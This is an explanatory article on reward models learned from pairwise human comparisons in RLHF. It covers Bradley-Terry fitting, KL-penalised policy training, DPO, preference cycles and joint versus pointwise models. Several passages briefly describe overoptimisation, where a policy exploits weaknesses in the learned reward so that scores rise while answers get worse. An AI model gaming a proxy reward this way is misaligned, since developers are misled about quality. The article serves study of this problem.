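# Can a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons stand in for human values?

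## What is a reward model, and what does it see?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer to it and returns a single number, the reward. To train it, developers have people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the network until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but struggle to write down what makes it good, such as summarising a text or giving advice.

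A policy in training produces far more answers than people could read, so the reward model scores them in people's place. Researchers have not settled how well it does this, especially for answers unlike the ones people compared.

### Collecting the comparisons

The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labelers and gathered prompts, mostly from customers using OpenAI's test interface. Models generated several answers to each prompt, and a labeler ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so labelers can produce many comparisons with little work. The reward model's training data included around 33,000 prompts.

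For training purposes, the record of a single comparison contains only a prompt, two answers and a choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps for its accuracy, length or cautious tone, but the record doesn't show which. The prompts and answer pairs that such records come from make up the comparison distribution.

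### From a language model to a score

A language model ends in a layer that converts its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a small one with a single output. Liu and colleagues write the result as

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, φ(x, y) the list of numbers that the network computes for the two together, and η a list of weights. For LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, φ is 4,096 numbers long. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the score. Training normally adjusts the whole network along with η.

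Something has to connect scores to choices, and the usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the formula predicts that A wins 88% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same 88%, so a score has meaning only relative to another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that answers written by labelers averaged 0. Chess ratings work the same way, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it is not always true.

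Training minimises the log loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

In the example, if the person chose A, the loss is 0.13 and the network changes little. If the person chose B, the loss is 2.13, and the push on the score difference is about seven times as strong, raising B's score and lowering A's. Over many thousands of comparisons, these adjustments produce a scoring function.

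The network processes the two answers separately. In the example code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one call runs the network on the prompt with the chosen answer, and another runs it on the prompt with the rejected answer. The code combines the two scores only when it computes the loss, by subtracting one from the other. Ouyang and colleagues used this separation to save computation, since nine ranked answers need only nine runs of the network to produce all 36 differences. When the network scores one answer, the other isn't part of the input, though it affects how the weights change because the size of the update depends on both scores. A reward model of this kind is a pointwise model, whereas a joint model takes both answers as input and predicts which is better.

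Once training is over, the subtraction disappears as well. There is one prompt, one answer and one number.

### Training a policy on the score

The policy usually starts as a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers written by people. This starting version is called the reference policy. Training then repeats three steps. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the learned score only approximates what people want, researchers call it the proxy reward.

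Left unchecked, the cycle favours anything that scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For each answer the policy gives, take the natural logarithm of the probability under the policy divided by the probability under the reference policy; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's answers. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted this quantity from the score:

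R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for deviating from π₀. An answer that has become 20 times as probable as it was under π₀ contributes 3 nats, so with β at 0.1 it loses 0.3 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output from differing too much from the outputs the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that the score is less reliable for answers unlike those in the training comparisons.

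Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A developer draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The reward model has no influence when n is 1, but with 1,000 answers, a single one with an undeserved high score can be chosen over better ones. Lambert also describes rejection sampling, a similar method in which developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Too much optimisation of either sort can raise the proxy reward while the answers get worse, a stage known as overoptimisation.

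### What "only shown one side" can mean

In its plainest sense, the phrase means that a pointwise model scores an answer with no other answer in its input for comparison. It can also refer to two problems with the data, which need different remedies.

A company that runs a chatbot has few pairwise comparisons but very large logs in which a user received one answer and copied it, shared it or did nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a reward model on such logs. A copied answer is good evidence that the user was satisfied, but an uncopied one is ambiguous, because people readily copy useful facts and rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they like. Wang and colleagues write this as Y = Y* × T, where the log records a copy (Y = 1) only if the user liked the answer (Y* = 1) and was also inclined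 to act (T = 1). If users copy one in five answers of some type, we can't tell from that rate alone whether a fifth of them were satisfied and all of those copied, or everyone was satisfied and a fifth copied.

ImplicitRM separately estimates how much users like an answer and how inclined they are to act, then uses both estimates to calculate how likely it is that a user was pleased with an answer they didn't copy. Its training objective is provably unbiased if those probabilities are correct, but that is a demanding condition because the probabilities are unknown. The experiments simulated the missing feedback on three public datasets that already had explicit ratings, so the encouraging results do not yet come from real users' behaviour.

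The remaining sense concerns answers that appeared in no comparison. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from policies trained only on written examples, and a smaller share from policies that had been through reinforcement learning. The 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage had no human labels. As optimisation proceeds, the policy gives answers that the earlier policies would rarely have given. Coverage means how well the comparison distribution includes such answers, and an answer is out of distribution when it is unlike the training data. The reward model still scores an out-of-distribution answer, and the score looks like any other. Comparisons of the new answers could narrow this gap, but adding a rival answer to the input would not close it.

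### From Atari games to current practice

Learning from preferences is older than modern language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who arrived at the idea independently in 2011. The present method descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect comparisons while the agent trained stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

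*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text, with a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues then applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked. Labelers preferred the answers of its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

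By 2026 the learned preference reward had become one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer against a known solution, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a primary stage of training with verifiable rewards, followed by software engineering tasks and then RLHF to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, notes that teams working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning entirely. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how an AI judge can grade an answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combine the grades into one reward. Preference models have also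 changed. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that takes two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, then scores and ranks them; the training compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. NVIDIA published a model of this type with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each of the policy's answers with the same fixed answer from Google's open model Gemma 4, and the reward is an average over rubric scores. These examples come from open models, and Lambert points out that the makers of the most complex systems have not released full details of their training.

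### Four things "reliable" can mean

Evidence that a reward model is reliable in one respect is often taken as evidence that it is reliable in another. The most modest claim of reliability is that the model predicts comparisons outside its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out labelers and 72.4% on the labelers whose choices were used in training. Labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

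That test used different judges, but the answers came from the same source as before. It therefore doesn't show that the reward model correctly ranks the trained policy's own answers. Those answers may be unlike the ones the reward model was trained on, and they may all be fairly good, which would make the differences between them smaller. Checking whether the model ranks them correctly requires new human comparisons of those answers.

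A reward model's accuracy on comparisons does not show whether maximising its score yields a good policy. A model that badly overrates one answer in ten thousand will pass almost any accuracy test, but optimisation can make that answer common. Errors can also be harmless. InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted labelers' preferences in more than a quarter of comparisons, yet labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Part of that gain, however, came from earlier training on written examples. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests rubric-based reward models on predicting preferences and on training policies, and concludes that researchers should evaluate the two separately.

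Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labelers' choices also depended on their instructions, which prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

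## What can be learned from comparisons when each answer is scored alone?

Some properties of a reward model's scores do not affect the choices it predicts, so no number of comparisons could determine them. Whether this matters depends on how developers use the scores.

### Level and scale

Take a reward function r(x, y) and add any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in score becomes

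[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant c(x) to every answer's score for prompt x leaves the predictions and the training loss unchanged. Setting an average score to zero, as Ouyang and colleagues did, fixes one number for the whole dataset, but c(x) can differ for every prompt. If an answer to a cooking question scores 3 and an answer to a legal question scores 1, the comparisons give no reason to think that the cooking answer is better.

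The scale of the scores is ambiguous too. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry formula from a simple account of judgement. Each answer has a true value v, each person perceives that value with some error, and the person picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with spread s, then

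P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)) / s))

If one answer's value is 1 higher than another's and the labelers' noise has a spread of 1, labelers prefer the better answer 73% of the time. The percentage is the same when the gap and the spread are both 10. Training on comparisons therefore recovers only the ratio v/s, where v is an answer's value and s is the spread of the labelers' noise.

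This would be a harmless choice of units if the noise were the same for every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) argues that the noise varies with how much attention a comparison needs. It distinguishes pairs whose answers are close in value from pairs where a large difference is hard to see. Suppose one of two medical answers has a dangerous dose in its third paragraph. Hurried labelers may split evenly between them, and a Bradley-Terry fit then treats the two answers as equally good. More labels from equally hurried people would confirm the mistake. If people notice the difference just enough to choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, then by Xing's bound it takes at least 324 independent labels to identify that answer with at most a 5% risk of error. Halving the attention roughly quadruples that number.

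Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer can help separate the noise on a prompt from the differences in reward. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this sometimes works if the strength labels are tied to fixed units of reward. A single comparison per prompt is never enough, however, and many preference datasets have only one.

### Why the level cancels in policy training

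Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for this kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result. Ambiguity about the level of the scores is harmless for policy training with a KL penalty, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the resulting policy.

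To see why, fix a prompt x and average the penalised reward over the policy's answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The probabilities must sum to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one answer and setting the result to zero gives

r(x, y) − β [ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y | x) gives the optimal policy:

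π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out this derivation. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that the solution is the unique maximum by rewriting the objective as

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

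The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Adding c(x) to every score multiplies each term in the numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the factor cancels. The policy receives more reward on that prompt but gives each answer with the same probability as before.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this cancellation into a training method. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

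r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore replace the score with the log ratio and train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. This is still a Bradley-Terry fit, and the problems with cycles and missing comparisons described below also apply.

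The scale of the scores does not cancel. Suppose two answers are equally probable under π₀ and score 2 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better-scoring answer 88% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.5. Doubling all the scores would have the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β by experiment corrects for a uniform error in scale without measuring it. But developers normally use one value of β for every prompt. On prompts where labelers were inattentive, the score gaps shrink and the policy moves less towards the better answer, even if the difference between the answers matters a great deal.

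### Comparing scores across prompts

Best-of-n sampling also chooses among answers to one prompt, so the level has no effect there either. The level does matter when developers pool answers to many prompts and keep those with the highest scores, for instance to select training data.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored four answers to each of 378 prompts with six reward models, and for each model kept the top 30% of all the answers. The kept answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it changed 23% to 50% of the selected answers and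 lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The original levels therefore contained useful information about which prompts had better answers. Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, where the Bradley-Terry loss does not reward a correct level, so in those models the information must have come from how the networks generalise. It may not appear with another model or dataset.

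Fixed thresholds are fragile for the same reason. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers to one half of the HelpSteer prompts. For five of the six models, that cutoff kept 26% to 35% of the answers to the other half, but 46% to 60% of those in a related dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of the increase may reflect better answers in HelpSteer2, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

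Absolute ratings can set the overall level of a prompt's scores, since a model trained to predict them is less accurate if it scores every answer to that prompt too high. In matched training runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that including each prompt's average rating in the training target raised the quality of the selected answers by about 0.1 points. Accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% against 76.1% for the larger of two networks, so anyone using the usual accuracy test would have chosen the model that selected worse answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) ties scores to an absolute scale by labelling only some of the comparisons as good, normal or bad.

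### What the fitted score measures

The usual theory assumes that true scores exist and asks how quickly training finds them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. They define the conditional preference distribution as

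ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

This is the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y won, and it exists whether or not people choose according to any score. It has Bradley-Terry form exactly when some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that the data include. The score is then log h(x, y).

One way to meet this condition is to draw the winner and the loser independently once the prompt is fixed. Write p₊(y | x) for the probability of an answer among winners and p₋(y | x) for its probability among losers. Substituting p₊(y | x) p₋(y′ | x) into the left-hand side gives h = p₊/p₋, and so

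r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

For example, an answer that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores log 3, or 1.10. One that makes up 2% of winners and 4% of losers scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The gap of 1.79 implies the first answer beats the second six times out of seven. Only the ratio of the two shares matters, so a rare answer can score high if it is much rarer among losers than among winners.

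Every record has one winner and one loser, so p₊/p₋ is an answer's wins divided by its losses. A good answer that was compared only with excellent ones may have lost as often as it won, which would make its log ratio zero. A Bradley-Terry fit can account for how strong the competing answers were, if other comparisons reveal it. The log ratio equals the Bradley-Terry score when winners and losers are independent, but they may not be independent in ordinary data, where a person picks the winner from two sampled answers. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that whenever the preferences have Bradley-Terry form, some independent distribution of winners and losers would produce the same preferences.

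Developers can make the two answers in a pair independent by having one model write the good answers and another write the bad ones. The score then measures how much more likely an answer is to come from the first model than from the second, which is useful only to the extent that the models differ only in quality. If the winner is an edited version of the loser, the two answers are strongly dependent, which Pukdee and colleagues take as a sign that the Bradley-Terry form may not fit.

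When no score fits the preferences exactly, training settles on a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss equals

constant + Σ w(x, {y, y′}) · KL( ω(y beats y′ | x) ‖ predicted probability that y beats y′ )

The sum runs over pairs, and w is the probability that a record in the dataset compares that pair. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted choice probability is from the observed one. Training therefore projects people's preferences onto the set of preferences that scores can express. Pairs that people compared more often count for more, and a pair that nobody compared has no weight.

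A model can fit the scores well without fitting the preferences well, as a synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, but only one set had Bradley-Terry form. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points where the form was correct, but was still 6.6 points where it was wrong. More data would not remove the part of that error due to the wrong form.

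### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that such cycles can arise systematically when people judge different pairs by different qualities. They might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone.

No set of scores can reproduce these choices. A formula in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives the probability that the Bradley-Terry model requires for the third pair once the other two are known:

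P(A beats C) = (0.7 × 0.7) / (1 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7) = 0.84

In fact people choose A over C only 30% of the time. Xing gives a general test, which adds up the log odds of each preference, log(p / (1 − p)), around a loop of comparisons. Scores can represent the preferences if and only if the sum is zero for every loop. Here each step contributes about 0.85, so the sum is 2.54.

The fit then depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collected. If the numbers are equal, the three answers are in symmetrical positions, so they receive equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If people compared C with A less often, the other two pairs have more influence on the fit. Those comparisons favour A over B and B over C, and the model fits both most easily by scoring A highest and C lowest. The table shows the scores that minimise the expected loss, with B set to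 zero.

| A–B and B–C comparisons (each) | C–A comparisons | Score of A | Score of C | Predicted chance that A beats C | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 60% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 78% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 84% | 30% |

If C–A comparisons are even slightly less frequent than the others, the fitted scores rank A above C, although people prefer C to A. A policy trained on these scores would move towards A. If C–A comparisons were the most frequent instead, C would get the highest score. The ranking changes only because the pairs are sampled at different rates, since people's preferences stay the same.

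Comparing every pair equally often doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking either. Xing gives an example in which answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and the majority is right about every pair. A beats B and C by only 60% to 40%, because its advantages are hard to notice, while B beats C by 88% to 12%. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, so it ranks B first.

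### Answers that no comparison links

A dataset might contain many answers to one prompt, some in prose and some as bulleted lists, where people compared prose only with prose and lists only with lists. Adding 5 points to every list's score leaves the differences within each group unchanged, so the loss is the same. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the best list is better than the worst piece of prose.

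Unlike a prompt-only term, this ambiguity does not cancel, because both groups answer the same prompt. If an arbitrary offset raises every list's score by one point and β is 0.1, the offset multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing a list rather than prose by exp(10), or about 22,000. It can also determine whether a list or prose wins in every best-of-n selection that includes both.

Such gaps are normal in language-model data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, so each model was compared with many others. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N answers. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires on the order of N log N comparisons. If a reward model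 stored a separate number for each answer, nearly every pair would lack any comparison linking its scores to those of other pairs.

The network's representation of the text links groups of answers that were never compared with each other. In the formula r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), all answers share the weights η, so a comparison between two poems can affect the score of a third if they have features in common. This works only for features that differ between the answers in some comparison. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states the condition for linear scores: two sets of weights predict the same choices if they give the same score gap for every pair of answers compared in the data. Suppose one feature records whether an answer is a list, and it has the same value for both answers in every comparison. Training η alone never changes that feature's weight from its starting value. When training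 adjusts the whole network, the score gap between lists and prose can shift as a side effect of learning something else. In both cases, the gap reflects the network's own tendencies, since no comparison set a list against prose. *ResponseRank* (2025) likewise limits meaningful comparison to answers or features connected by similar training comparisons.

Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call connectivity. Take any two scoring functions, f and g, that the network could represent. Measure how much they disagree about score gaps on the training pairs, and divide by how much they disagree about the answers on which the model will be used:

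connectivity = smallest value, over all f and g, of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

Δf is the gap f assigns to a training pair, and the variance is taken over answers to the same prompt in the intended use. When connectivity is small, two functions can be almost identical on the training pairs and still rank the new answers very differently. For the lists and prose, connectivity can be zero. The bound Pukdee and colleagues prove on the error in score gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

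A reward model puts two answers in the right order if the error in its estimated score gap is smaller than the true gap, or margin. A small error can therefore reverse the order of two answers whose true scores are close.

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how the losing answers were chosen. Connectivity was low when the losers were nearly all bad or nearly all good, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. Increasing connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough, and even high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

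They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, fitting only the final layer η on top of a fixed language model. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
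| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP covers a broader range of comparisons than the two safety-focused datasets and gave better accuracy despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But the evidence is thin, because there are only four datasets, the one with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than HH-RLHF, and the test labels came from another reward model. Experiments on unfamiliar answers are needed to show how networks behave where comparisons are missing.

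### When one score per answer is enough

Scoring each answer alone works well when preferences are nearly consistent around any loop of comparisons and the comparisons link the kinds of answers the policy will give. Researchers have long disagreed about how common circular preferences are, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) acknowledges the disagreement but notes that such cycles keep appearing in empirical work.

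In the one large case that Xing measured, giving each language model a single score lost very little information. The data were 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena between 32 models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess was statistically significant, but the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison (about 0.0013 after allowing for noise), and a vote can carry up to one bit. However, each score averaged a model's results over many prompts and voters. Averaging can hide cycles among individual answers or create cycles that no single voter has.

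How precise a reward model must be depends on how it will be used. Sun and colleagues argue that it only has to rank answers correctly, so any transformation of the reward that preserves their order is acceptable. This is correct for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the top answer. But a policy trained with a KL penalty weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore matter too, and two reward models with identical rankings can produce quite different policies.

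## Does the reward model need to see both answers?

A joint model reads both answers together and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. Its probabilities don't have to come from scores, so it can represent a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a pointwise model cannot. A joint model can also compare the answers. If they give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, and a network that reads one answer at a time can't detect the disagreement.

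### The price of reading two answers

Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n−1)/2 calls to the model, so 10 answers need 45 calls and 64 answers need 2,016. A pointwise model needs one call per answer. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, cites the number of pairwise calls as a reason for training policies on pointwise rewards. Comparing only some pairs, or comparing every answer with one reference answer, takes fewer calls, but an answer's reward then depends on which answer it was compared with. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) avoid pairwise calls by using a model that reads a whole group of answers and writes out a score for each and a ranking.

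A joint model can also favour an answer because of its position. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the way language models process text. Each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the network processes the two answers differently. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect but leaves the output asymmetric. Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. If swapping the answers changes which one the model prefers, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as 50%. A model with 80% accuracy might therefore be right in both orders on 80% of pairs, or right in both orders on 60% and inconsistent on the other 40%.

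Developers can train a reward model to depend less on the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers should only reverse the sign of the predicted difference, and *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a penalty that grows with any departure from this. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports a training method that raised a consistency score by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a standard fine-tuning method.

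A joint model doesn't score answers individually. A developer who wants to block every answer below some standard has to choose other answers to compare each one against and average its win probabilities, and the result depends on which answers are chosen.

### Representing a cycle with separate inputs

Some of the flexibility of a joint model is available without reading the answers together. Zhang and colleagues' general preference model processes each answer separately, as a pointwise model does, but gives it a list of numbers instead of one score. A fixed formula then compares two lists. In the simplest version each answer is a point on a circle, and

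log odds that A beats B = λ · sin(angle of A − angle of B)

where λ depends on the prompt. Put A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°. Going round the cycle, from A against B to B against C to C against A, each sine is 0.87. With λ at 0.98 the log odds are 0.85 every time, which is a 70% chance. Swapping two answers changes only the sign, so order has no effect, and n answers need only n runs of the network. Larger models combine several circles with different weights.

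On artificial datasets built from cycles, this model predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data scored between 50% and 63%. The test used new pairings of answers already in the training data, so it measured how well a model can represent a cycle more than how well it can predict one among new answers. The Bradley-Terry result was close to the maximum possible, since scores can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. On RewardBench, a standard test of preference prediction, the general preference model scored 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9% when both started from a model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

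### Training a policy without a score

If preferences form a cycle, there is no best answer for a policy to move towards. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the goal of a high score with the goal of winning comparisons against any rival policy:

π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

A model that compares two answers directly defines a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Because the game is symmetric, no rival beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

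An example from Munos and colleagues, adapted here with round numbers, shows how the two goals differ. Three groups judge answers A, B and C. The first group, 30% of the population, prefers B to A. The second, 35%, prefers A to C, and the third, also 35%, prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. No individual has circular preferences, but the population does. B beats A 65% of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit scores A slightly above the others, so a policy that only maximises the score always answers A, which loses to B 65% of the time. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. If the first group became slightly larger than the others, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to B, while the Nash policy would hardly change.

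A KL penalty reduces the contrast. The fitted scores here are only about 0.03 apart, so if the penalty's weight β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, the usual method gives A 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%. With β at 0.01, A's share rises to 96%. A random mixture represents the three groups more evenly, but whether it serves people better is debatable, because the person asking still receives one answer, which may be the one their group likes least.

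Munos and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by having the policy generate one answer and an opponent generate another. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The reward is the joint model's probability that the policy's answer wins, minus one half, with a KL penalty as before. They prove that, in an idealised setting where each answer has its own adjustable probability, the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

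Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash policy to a conventionally trained one 59.8% of the time. Results depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A policy trained against itself won 48.9% of comparisons with the conventional policy, and one trained only against the reference policy won 14.8%. The researchers caution that this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the preference model and the reward model were different networks and may have differed in quality.

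They also argue that a joint model should depend less on which comparisons the developers collected. When no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all the preferences, the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. A joint model can fit each pair separately, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network it recovers the true preference for every pair, but only among answers that the data-generating policies could produce. When both answers are unlike anything in the comparisons, a joint model has to extrapolate, as a pointwise model does.

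### Head-to-head results

The cleanest comparison comes from images. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained both kinds of model on top of the same frozen image network to judge generated pictures of vehicles in driving scenes. The joint model, which sees both pictures together, predicted 95% of test preferences correctly, while the pointwise model, which scores each picture separately, predicted 91%.

For text, much of the evidence comes from language models that are prompted to act as judges but not trained on preferences. *MENLO* (2025) had such judges rate how much answers in 47 languages sounded like a native speaker's. Showing the judges both answers at once raised their agreement with human preferences by up to 18 percentage points over scoring each answer alone. Adding worked examples to the prompt for scoring answers alone didn't close the gap, which still averaged 15 points.

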